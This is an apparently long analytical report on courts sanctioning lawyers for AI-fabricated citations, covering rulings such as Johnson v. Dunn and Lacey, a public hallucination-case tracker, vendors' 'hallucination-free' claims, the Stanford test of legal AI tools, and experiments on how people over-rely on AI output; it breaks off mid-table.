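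Buether Joe & Counselors banned AI outright, a stricter policy than Butler Snow's, but the ban didn't help Joe or Kula. Joe didn't explain how the firm enforced it, and the fake citations came from Seth, whom it didn't cover. Robinson ordered Joe to adopt procedures that would ensure accurate citations and to file a certificate describing them. Seth promised never to use AI to find cases again, but she gave him a similar order because his promise didn't include checking citations. She was right to care more about checking than about the tool, because a rule that someone must open every cited case works wherever the citation came from.

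In *Wadsworth*, Morgan & Morgan had apparently launched the tool that invented the cases, so it had more control over the error than Butler Snow, whose lawyer used ChatGPT against the firm's rules. Rankin didn't discuss how this control affects the firm's responsibility. After the error, Morgan & Morgan added a notice that users must verify the output. A firm that supplies its own tool is partly in the position of a vendor, and could consider blocking citations that match no known case. It deserves less credit for training people not to misuse the tool if it could have made the misuse harder.

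Neither firm's policy was part of Wilner's reasons in *Lacey*. He held the two firms jointly liable for about $26,100 for his own time on the matter, plus $5,000 of the nearly $25,000 that the defence had spent. Joint liability suits this error because both firms contributed to it. Copeland's firm passed on unchecked material without a warning, and K&L Gates filed it without checking it. But a large firm can easily pay its share of $31,100, and Wilner expected much of the deterrence to come from his refusal to consider the briefs or grant the evidence requested in them. That penalty fell on the client, who he agreed was "clearly not at fault".

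### Blaming juniors and shielding colleagues

Senior lawyers gain little by blaming their subordinates. Lunsford said that in his group the younger lawyers drafted, whoever added a citation was expected to check it, and much of the law came from the team's earlier briefs. Manasco said that this deepened her concerns. A supervisor who says others were supposed to check the citations can expect to be asked what he did to make sure of it, and Lunsford had done nothing. About three hours after Manasco ordered him to explain himself, he had also asked to skip the hearing.

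The Buchalter case is only an apparent exception. The law firm escaped sanctions after an associate took the blame, but the judge relied on the steps taken to put things right, and the associate was the one who had used the AI.

One lawyer also cannot take the blame for everyone. Reeves and Seth each asked the judge to spare their colleagues, but both judges punished the colleagues anyway. This follows from treating a signature as a personal promise. Seth can admit that he checked nothing and say that he didn't invent anything on purpose, but Kula still had not read the brief.

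Courts give junior lawyers some leniency. Robinson found that Doell had broken Rule 11 by signing without a reasonable inquiry into Seth's research, but she imposed no further sanction. Doell was an associate, Seth had thirty years' experience, and Doell's superiors hadn't asked him for a substantive review. Cranford also trusted a more senior lawyer's citations but got no leniency. He was an experienced lawyer who filed both motions himself. Nobody had told him not to check the citations, but he didn't usually check those his supervisors added.

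### When local counsel escape

Local counsel usually say that they had little time and no part in the research, but this rarely clears them of a breach. Goody hadn't received the motions, and Cooper got the *Lexos* briefs on the day they were due, yet each paid $1,000. Gifford (2025), in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, told Wyoming lawyers that the ruling was a "warning shot across the bow" for local counsel.

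Robinson explained why judges expect local counsel to do more than sign. The Kansas court doesn't let outside lawyers file papers directly, and it requires local counsel to participate meaningfully. Judges know the local lawyer, which gives the filing a "presumption of legitimacy". If local counsel pass on whatever they receive, that trust is misplaced. Looking up five citations would take a few minutes, even on the afternoon of a deadline, so a late draft is a poor excuse for checking none.

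The Delaware lawyer was still in breach, but he avoided a penalty by taking responsibility despite having received the brief late. It is hard to draw a reliable rule from this, because Cooper also received a late draft and apologised. His firm had also begun a policy of checking every citation when its lawyers act as local counsel. One difference may be that Cooper had caught and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier *Lexos* brief, which showed that he knew how to check citations and knew that his colleagues' drafts could contain mistakes.

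### The dispute over *Johnson v. Dunn*

Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, referred them to the bar, and made them send her order to the clients, opponents and judge in each of their pending cases and to every lawyer at their firm. She reviewed earlier rulings, most of which had imposed fines between $500 and $5,000, and concluded from the number of examples she found that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She decided against suspending them because the firm's investigations had found no other fake citations.

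Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) argue in *Reasonable or Overreach?* that the sanctions in *Johnson* were disproportionate. They point out that only Reeves knew about the AI, that the motions stated the law correctly apart from the citations, and that the opponent lost little beyond the work of exposing the errors. All three lawyers admitted fault. In *In re Martin*, decided the same month, a bankruptcy judge imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course for fabricated material. *Lacey* was arguably worse than *Johnson* because the lawyers resubmitted a defective brief after a warning, yet no individual paid anything.

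They propose that judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four matters: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the response after discovery, and the need for deterrence. Mostly low or medium ratings would lead to corrections, costs or training. Judges would reserve removal and referral to the bar for cases that rate high. They think this would have produced lighter penalties in *Johnson*, and different ones for each lawyer.

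Their point about harm is the weakest. Manasco called it "pure luck" that real cases supported the same propositions, and she didn't want to encourage lawyers who feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. Wilner, whose restraint Artigliere and Hamilton admire, also rejected this excuse. If luck shouldn't reduce a lawyer's blame, it shouldn't matter much that the invented cases happened to get the law right.

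They are more convincing about the uniform penalties. Reeves ignored explicit warnings. Cranford trusted a partner, much as Schwartz in *Cohen* trusted a well-known colleague, and Furman found no bad faith in that case. Manasco called the conduct of all three worse than recklessness, but Cranford and Lunsford apparently never suspected a fake, so they were only negligent, even if badly so. Rankin and Robinson, by contrast, graded their penalties by role.

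Manasco is only half right about deterrence. Suppose that skipping the check saves a lawyer $500 and that one in 100 who skip it are sanctioned. A purely self-interested lawyer would then keep skipping it unless the penalty was above $50,000, so a $3,000 fine is far too small. Losing the case and having to tell every client might be enough. But the number of sanctions rulings doesn't show that fines fail, because AI use was growing and lawyers who were deterred leave no record. More than half of the matters in the tracker that Demir cites date from 2026, after *Johnson*, which by Manasco's reasoning would show that harsher penalties fail too.

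Artigliere and Hamilton prefer milder penalties and suggest that Manasco could have made the lawyers pay the opponent's costs, but that too would have required a finding equivalent to bad faith. She had concluded that neither Rule 11 nor the discovery rules covered these false citations. That left only the court's inherent power, which requires such a finding even for a small award. (Wilner cited both sets of rules in *Lacey*, also a discovery dispute, without discussing Rule 11's exception for discovery.) If Cranford was merely negligent, then on Manasco's reading she could not have sanctioned him at all. Extending Rule 11 to false citations in discovery motions would let judges fine a negligent lawyer without finding bad faith.

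## What databases of court decisions show about sanctions

Most of the rulings discussed so far are well known, and rulings tend to become well known because they are harsh or strange. To find out what usually happens to a lawyer who files a fabricated authority, we would need a list of all such rulings. The closest thing is *AI Hallucination Cases*, the public tracker that Demir's figures come from. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 to find out whether AI fabrications were really a problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

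### What an entry means

Charlotin collects decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes including them as a "judgment call".

Each entry lists the court, the date, the type of party, the tool, the kinds of false material, the outcome and any monetary penalty. No column records what the lawyer knew, so the database can't directly show whether courts punish carelessness less than deceit. Finding that out requires reading the rulings.

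Many entries in Charlotin's database don't involve a sanction. Of 50 entries from November 4 to 17, 2025, as Charlotin had coded them by spring 2026, 29 concern pro se litigants. Sixteen of those list no outcome, and ten list only a warning. One litigant paid $100. Nineteen entries concern lawyers, and eleven of those list no outcome, a warning, an admonishment or an order to explain.

The outcome column can also understate or overstate a sanction. *Lnu* is listed as an order to explain, but it ended in two six-month suspensions. The entry for *Grimmer v. Citibank* lists the outcome as "Complaint dismissed with prejudice", which looks like a severe punishment for fake citations, but according to its notes, the judge declined to pursue Rule 11 sanctions, partly because the plaintiff had apologised.

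### Whether the problem is shrinking

Quarterly case counts fell during 2026. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues had still described the number of filings with fabricated citations as growing steadily.

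That may be right, but the decline could also come from lawyers checking more, or from judges now mentioning fake citations only in passing. Recent decisions also take time to reach the database. So the decline doesn't show that harsher sanctions work.

The total also depends on the database. Westlaw and Lexis attach a notice to decisions that discuss unverifiable citations, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared their coverage with Charlotin's list in early June. Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw had 797. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin listed about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152.

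### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most entries concern people representing themselves. In April 2026 the tracker listed 803 of them, 509 lawyers and 16 judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers make up a smaller share in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

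Lee warns that these shares aren't error rates. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings each group writes with AI, and nobody counts that. The best partial estimate comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which looks for signs of AI drafting in complaints that pro se plaintiffs filed in two large categories of federal cases. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also show these signs. After subtracting that baseline, Cohen-Sasson finds signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of the complaints that weren't written on a court form.

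Pro se plaintiffs brought an average of 6,423 federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, or about 73,000 by the end of September 2025. If AI drafted even one in ten of those complaints, that would be about 7,300. By comparison, Charlotin's database had roughly 160 US cases involving pro se litigants in early October 2025, across all courts and types of filing.

Either AI-drafted complaints seldom contain fabricated citations, or most of the fabrications go unnoticed. The second is at least plausible, because the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged cite more law than others but are more likely to be dismissed early (61.1% against 53.6%). An opponent who is about to win anyway has little reason to check the citations. There is no similar estimate for lawyers' briefs.

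### Small firms and ChatGPT

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined the 114 US cases involving lawyers that the database held in October 2025. These cases involved 129 firms, including a few government offices. Half were solo practices and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

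Whether small firms are caught more often per brief than larger firms depends on their share of all briefs filed. If they file 90%, the rates are the same. If they file 75%, their rate is three times as high. Even that wouldn't show that small firms are more careless, since they may just have fewer people to check citations and worse access to legal databases. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and too little support, which make skipping the check easier to understand but don't make it reasonable.

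Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw products in six and Lexis products in three. Results were similar a year later, when Vaquill AI downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and found a named tool in 117 of 587 US entries involving lawyers. It found ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers in some 30 to 40.

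These figures don't show which tools are most dangerous. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it. Lawyers also choose what to tell the judge, and saying they used Westlaw sounds better than saying they asked a chatbot.

### How large the penalties are

Of the 587 entries Vaquill AI counted, 158 list a monetary penalty above $1, and the median penalty among those is $3,000. Most lawyers in the database therefore have no monetary penalty on record, though some of their cases were still open. A separate column lists professional sanctions for 116 entries.

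In April 2025 a New York judge wrote that sanctions for fabricated citations tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported much higher figures. Some penalties are larger now, and 69 of the 158 sums are $5,000 or more, but their median is still well within the judge's range.

The largest monetary sanctions usually cover the opponent's legal fees. In Illinois, for example, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fabricated citations. Such an award depends on how much work the opponent did, so the dollar amounts in a database are a poor guide to how much blame the judge assigned.

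### What lawyers say when they are caught

For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, 404 Media used Charlotin's database in 2025 to find cases in which lawyers had formally explained themselves, then bought or downloaded the court records. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One in Indiana had three days to write a brief and gave it to a paralegal. One in Texas blamed email trouble, an absent assistant and a law clerk who had used AI, and attached a $480 computer repair invoice.

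Nearly all of these are explanations of why nobody checked. If they are true, the lawyers didn't know that the cases were fake, but most did know that they hadn't opened them. A Louisiana lawyer's account is closer to that of lawyer E, who checked with another AI tool. She said that she had verified her citations in a Westlaw product without realising that it used AI. (She also admitted that she hadn't independently verified every citation.)

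*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), the main study of how candor affects sanctions, reviewed 100 of the database's most recent resolved US cases involving lawyers. A stricter sample included only cases with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough detail to judge how the lawyer had responded.

The consequences depended first on how serious the original error was, and nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or added new errors after a warning, and much less common when they promptly admitted the problem. Feldman's public summary gives no rates, so the size of these differences is unclear.

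If nearly every serious error leads to a serious consequence, as in the first finding, honesty can't have spared many of the lawyers who made serious errors. It must have mainly helped lawyers who made smaller ones.

### Why candor may look more useful than it is

A lawyer with one wrong citation can confess cheaply, while a lawyer with twenty fakes has more to lose and more reason to make excuses. Honest lawyers might then get lighter penalties just because their errors were smaller. Here is an invented example in which candor makes no difference at all:

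| Lawyers who suffer a serious consequence | Small error | Large error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted it promptly | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 100 |
| Gave a misleading explanation | 4 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 68 of 100 |

Within each column the risk is the same for both groups, 20% for small errors and 80% for large ones. In the totals, however, admitting the error appears to cut the risk by more than half.

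Candor probably does affect sanctions, as the judges' remarks in *Lnu* and *Fletcher* suggest, but judges weigh many factors at once. Rovini lists the number of fabrications, repetition after a warning, prompt correction, remorse and the effect on the case. A lawyer who does badly on one of these often does badly on the others.

Another problem is that researchers usually learn how candid a lawyer was from the ruling, which the judge wrote to justify the penalty. A judge may describe the same explanation as "forthcoming" or evasive depending on whether the judge has already decided to be lenient or harsh. One New York lawyer in the 404 Media collection told the court that a clerk had drafted the brief using Google, that the lawyer hadn't checked the citations and took full responsibility, and that the main reason was the recent death of the lawyer's husband. That could count as a full confession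 or as shifting blame. If the researcher follows the judge's description, any link the study finds between candor and lighter penalties will partly reflect how judges justify their decisions.

### Errors that never reach a ruling

A fake citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Opponents often don't notice. In the California appeal that ended in a $10,000 fine, the other side apparently learned of the fabrications only when the judges raised them, according to the ABA Journal. Public rulings can also be hard to find. A Hawaii lawyer who paid a $100 sanction told 404 Media that other lawyers in the district had been sanctioned too, but that nobody would find the rulings without knowing what to search for.

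Briefs with many fake citations are easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in the databases. If each fake had a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, a brief with one fake would be caught 10% of the time and a brief with ten fakes 65% of the time. If lawyers filed 1,000 briefs with one fake and 100 with ten, a database would contain about 100 of the former and 65 of the latter. Briefs with ten fakes would then be 9% of these filings but 39% of the entries.

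Cases missing from the databases can also hide the benefits of honesty. If a lawyer finds a fabricated citation, tells the judge the same day and withdraws the brief, the judge may issue a one-line order with no mention of AI, and the case will never be recorded. Such omissions would make candor look less useful than it is. The fact that small errors are easier to admit has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which distortion is larger.

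Robert quotes Charlotin as saying that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Law professor Oliver Roberts writes in *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the true number is likely much higher than the public count. Both could be right, since the recorded cases are few compared with all litigation, and unrecorded ones could outnumber them several times over.

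### What a better study would need

A study that separates candor from severity would have to start with filings instead of rulings. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from court records, check every citation and follow each false one to see whether anybody noticed. They would rate each error's severity from the brief alone, by the number of fakes, their type and their importance to the argument. Other raters who hadn't seen the ruling or the penalty would judge the lawyer's candor from the content and date of his or her first response.

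The study would then compare lawyers who made similar errors and had similar records, preferably before the same judge. It would need many lawyers who confessed to a serious error and many who lied about a trivial one, but a sample of 100 cases may contain few of either. Alternatively, researchers could give judges the same hypothetical brief and vary only the lawyer's letter of explanation. That would isolate the effect of candor, though judges might be more forgiving of a hypothetical lawyer than a real one.

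Roberts wants Congress to make the federal courts report all AI-related sanctions, as they already do for certain sanctions in bankruptcy cases. These reports would fill many of the gaps in Charlotin's list. But they would omit the cases that researchers studying candor need most, those in which a judge accepted a prompt apology and imposed no sanction.

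## What vendors promised and what tests of the tools found

Some lawyers who file fabricated authorities say the company behind the tool had reassured them. One told a court that they had been wary of AI because of horror stories about invented cases, until the vendor Eve described its safeguards in training sessions at their firm. If vendors oversold their tools, they may share the blame. Their share depends on what they promised, what they could foresee, and whether they could have built something safer.

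### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin, who runs the database of court cases, used archived web pages to compare vendors' past and current claims about hallucinations (false statements by an AI).

When LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all US customers in October 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). The company's blog post *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* said that the promise was "not perfection" and covered only the linked citations.

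The word "linked" makes this promise much narrower than it seems. An invented case has no document to link to, so the claim is true almost by definition. It also doesn't promise that the linked case supports the sentence that cites it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be hallucination-free in this sense. A busy lawyer could easily have taken the phrase to mean more. At least one lawyer who did quoted the post to a court to explain why he had relied on Lexis+ AI, and the court fined him $3,500.

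LexisNexis has since changed the post. The current version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable". This is arguably a bigger promise than the old one, since a link to a real but irrelevant case isn't reliable. LexisNexis still used the old phrase on a sign-on page in 2026.

Casetext put no such limit on its claim that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". It said the tool answered only from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext in August 2023, wrote of its Westlaw tool that "we avoid [hallucinations]" by relying on trusted content, but in the same piece it told lawyers to check the sources. Harvey, a start-up, was more careful. Charlotin found little sign that Harvey ever promised error-free output, and in October 2024 the company published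 a benchmark of its own hallucination rate.

Charlotin found that the main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, though most still overclaimed. He had expected to find that vendors once promised perfection and then quietly retreated, which he concluded was only partly true. He looked only at written marketing, and salespeople may have promised more.

Vendors now usually tell lawyers to verify everything. LexisNexis (2025) wrote in August that users must thoroughly vet every linked citation before putting it in a court filing. The advice often comes alongside strong claims. Thomson Reuters advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI", and its *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* credits professional tools with "95%+ accuracy" without citing a test. Even at 95% accuracy, a lawyer who asks 20 questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, assuming the errors are independent.

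### The Stanford test

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first preregistered test of these products. They wrote 202 questions and published their plan before running them, so that they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. (One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.)

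The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false claim or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A separate grader agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
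| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. But among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about one in five and the other two tools in nearly half, and those two weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Most of the published examples involve real law that the tool got wrong, so these figures aren't rates of fabricated cases. Westlaw's tool described one U.S. Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held, and another as reversed by the Nebraska Supreme Court, although no state court can reverse the U.S. Supreme Court. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. Poor search results were the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, at 47%.

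Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would fail, so length might explain about half of the gap.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own practice guides. Emily Colbert, the company's head of product, explained in *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use* that the tool wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. This is a fair point about the tool's many refusals to answer, but Magesh and colleagues had asked for the Westlaw tool three times, and the company had turned them down.

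When Magesh and colleagues did test the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. The 90% figure can't be assessed without the questions and grades. The unusual questions don't explain much, because the tools did best on the oddest ones, those with false assumptions. Still, the researchers don't claim to have measured the error rate in everyday use. They made their questions hard on purpose, and a tool could be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 42% of the time on theirs.

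LexisNexis told Lerner, a Law360 reporter, that its internal research had also found a lower rate. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that companies that make such claims have a responsibility to provide evidence.

LexisNexis also used the study as advertising. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three* compares Lexis+ AI with its rival's Ask Practical Law AI, which gave accurate responses less than a third as often. Lexis+ AI gave them about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's research tool.

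The study by Magesh and colleagues is good evidence of what the tools could do when vendors made their boldest claims. A lawyer who relied on the "hallucination-free" claim in early 2024 was using something close to what they tested. Charlotin thinks that people who still cite the study against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe", because the tools are now much better. He is right that it doesn't measure current products, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

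### Newer tests

Tools have improved, but not every new model is better at citations. In the test of eight ChatGPT generations described earlier, the share of false citations fell sharply and then rose again. Liu and colleagues chose the models that free users got by default, so their results better reflect the tools a pro se litigant was likely to use than the best models or legal products. The results end in late 2025.

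The same researchers' June 2026 test of AI citation checkers used 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, half with planted errors, and 300 case descriptions written by language models. The checkers could search CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and the web.

GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest strong model in the test, ran in a different software setup. It found 63% of the errors, and about one in four of its warnings was a false alarm. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 21 more than Opus but raise about 100 more false alarms. If each takes a minute to dismiss, the extra work would take under two hours and is probably worth doing before filing a brief. Newer models may well do better than either.

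Many of the mistakes came from missing data. A lookup in CourtListener didn't find 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds. In Liu and colleagues' results, wrong page numbers were harder to detect than misdescribed cases, largely because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. They nevertheless conclude that misdescribed cases are the hardest errors to detect. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have the official page numbers, so they are better placed to build a good checker than the researchers were.

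In Demir's October 2026 test, six models often chose a wrong holding when no right one was available. This is a different weakness, and the evidence for it calls for more caution. The models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them on their lowest reasoning settings. Demir gave them a passage from the opinion that cited the case, but not the case itself, which a legal research tool could retrieve. The results show how readily a cheap model guesses, but they don't measure how often a good legal product would cite the wrong case.

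### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, whose proof about false output appeared earlier, also explain why later training doesn't stop it. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a citation with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward guessing.

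A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs *m* points and the model is right with probability *p*, guessing pays only if

$$p > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess, but if it loses nine points, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

Vendors are similarly tempted to make their tools less cautious, because lawyers won't pay much for a tool that rarely answers. LexisNexis's headline about accurate responses uses a measure that counts a refusal as just as bad as a false answer. By that measure, Lexis+ AI did more than three times as well as Ask Practical Law AI, but the two hallucinated at about the same rate. Ask Practical Law AI scored lower because it gave far more incomplete answers.

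Developers can choose how cautious to make a model. Demir trained two versions of the same small model, each in about 90 minutes. The more cautious version picked a wrong holding in 31% of the questions that had no right answer and declined to answer 25% of those that had one. The other version's rates were 38% and 7%. The more cautious version may be the better tool for legal citations, since a lawyer who gets a needless refusal has to do a search, but one who files a wrong citation can be sanctioned.

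### What vendors could foresee

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk because one can calculate when it will happen. They reduce a language model to a single attention head, the component that decides how much weight each earlier word gets. They sort everything the model might write into four types, each represented by a short list of numbers: neutral facts, correct law, unsettled questions and falsehoods. At each step, the model writes the type that best matches a weighted average of what came before. Given a prompt based on *Mata*, it produces two neutral statements and six correct ones, then switches to falsehood. They conclude that unsettled questions are the main trigger, and that a run of good answers gives the lawyer false confidence just before the fabrication.

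The switch comes entirely from the numbers they chose. Correct law has the values (0.8, 0) and falsehood has (0.9, 0.5). If the weighted average is (*x*, *y*), falsehood beats correct law when

$$0.9x + 0.5y > 0.8x, \quad \text{or} \quad x > -5y$$

The prompt makes *y* negative, but every correct statement moves *y* closer to zero and raises *x*, so the switch must eventually happen. It would never happen if the 0.9 were 0.7. The unsettled question doesn't have the effect they describe. If we remove it from the prompt and repeat their calculation, the falsehood appears after two correct statements instead of six.

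Restrepo and colleagues correctly conclude that fabrication is foreseeable, though they call their model a deliberate simplification and did not test a real one. Much simpler evidence supports the same conclusion. *Mata* was national news months before Lexis+ AI went on general sale, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations because buyers were already worried about fake ones. Colbert called hallucinations "well-known issues" with language models. Thomson Reuters says its Westlaw tool has carried a notice since launch that it can "occasionally produce inaccuracies".

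A vendor that warns of false output can't plausibly claim to be surprised by it. *Mata* also showed that some lawyers file what a tool gives them without opening the cases, so vendors could foresee that a notice wouldn't stop everyone. Whether a notice is enough to protect vendors is a separate legal question.

### What an automatic check would catch

The simplest safeguard is to look up every citation in a database before showing it to the user. Here is what that would and wouldn't catch, along with how GPT-5 did in Liu and colleagues' test:

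| Error | Does a lookup catch it? | What else is needed | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Yes, if the database is complete | Nothing | Over 80% |
| Real citation with the wrong case name | Only if it compares the two | A name match | Over 80% |
| Invented quotation | No | A search of the case's text | 95% |
| Wrong page number | No | Text with official page numbers | 53% |
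| Misdescribed case | No | Reading the case | 83% |
| Overruled case | No | A record of how later courts treated it | Not tested |
| False statement of law with no citation | No | Research from scratch | Not tested |

Looking up the citations would have caught all six fake cases in *Mata*, but not the error in the Lexis+ AI answer that credited a real case to a fictional judge. It would also have missed errors in many of the matters in Charlotin's database, where misdescribed authorities are common.

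Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case (last row of the table). They suspect that a safeguard in the system removed citations to overruled cases but kept the sentences that relied on them, which would have made the bad law harder to spot.

Vendors could have built the lookup early. In 2024 Wellen described a step that confirms the cases Lexis+ AI cites are real. In May 2026 LexisNexis announced Shepard's Verify, which also checks citations in text lawyers wrote themselves, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). A lawyer could use it to catch a fake citation from ChatGPT. LawSites notes that it apparently doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Searching a case for a quotation is hardly more difficult than looking the case up, and a vendor that owns the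 full text has little excuse for not checking quotations.

Checking for misdescribed cases is harder, but it is getting cheaper. Demir had a second, very cheap model answer the same questions as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and accepted an answer only when the two agreed. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, for about 1% more in computing costs. But this made more work for people, because the check sent more items for review even though the right holding was there (12.7%, up from 3.0%). The second model belongs to a type that first appeared in September 2026, so nobody can blame a vendor for not using it in 2023.

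A company that sells a general chatbot usually has no legal database of its own, but it could check citations against CourtListener. CourtListener has gaps, so blocking every citation missing from it would remove some real cases. The company could instead keep those citations and warn users that the cases weren't found, so that a pro se litigant would know which ones to look up first.

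## Experiments on how people check AI output and assign blame

A notice that a case wasn't found is useful only if the person who sees it checks whether the case exists. Firms, vendors and courts rely on warnings, and judges draw conclusions about lawyers who ignore them. Experiments suggest that warnings change what people believe about AI more than how they use its answers.

### What warnings change

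Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for both. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries. It had no significant effect on whether they checked the maths, which they seldom did. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's maths. Others said the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines, left them less time to check.

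A legal citation is more like a source summary than a maths problem, so this result is slightly encouraging for firms that warn their lawyers specifically about invented cases. But the article gives no checking rates, so the improvement may be small.

Other warnings have done less. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't help. (A student who can't solve a puzzle may have no way to check the suggestion, whereas a lawyer can look up a case in a minute.)

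*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Warning participants beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer, like those on many real platforms, had no effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes this as a dissociation between knowing AI's limits and resisting a particular false output.

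It can be rational to know a chatbot's limits and still trust a particular answer. Any one citation it gives is probably real, even when a brief contains so many that at least one is likely to be fake.

Researchers at the Wharton School gave people feedback after each item and cash for correct answers. Both reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it, according to Scientific American. The magazine also describes an experiment in which people sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants for a simulated drone strike, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. People's first judgments were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with.

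In an image task where the advice was right only half the time, people who liked AI did worse than people who didn't, but only if they thought the advice came from an AI. Lawyers who draft with chatbots presumably like them, so they may trust their output more than the average lawyer would.

### Legal advice from an unnamed source

Some lawyers file AI output without knowing it came from AI, as David Schwartz did in *Cohen*. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested how lay people in the UK respond to legal advice when they don't know who wrote it. They put 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT and to specialist lawyers, then asked participants to rate from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the answers.

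| Average confidence | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
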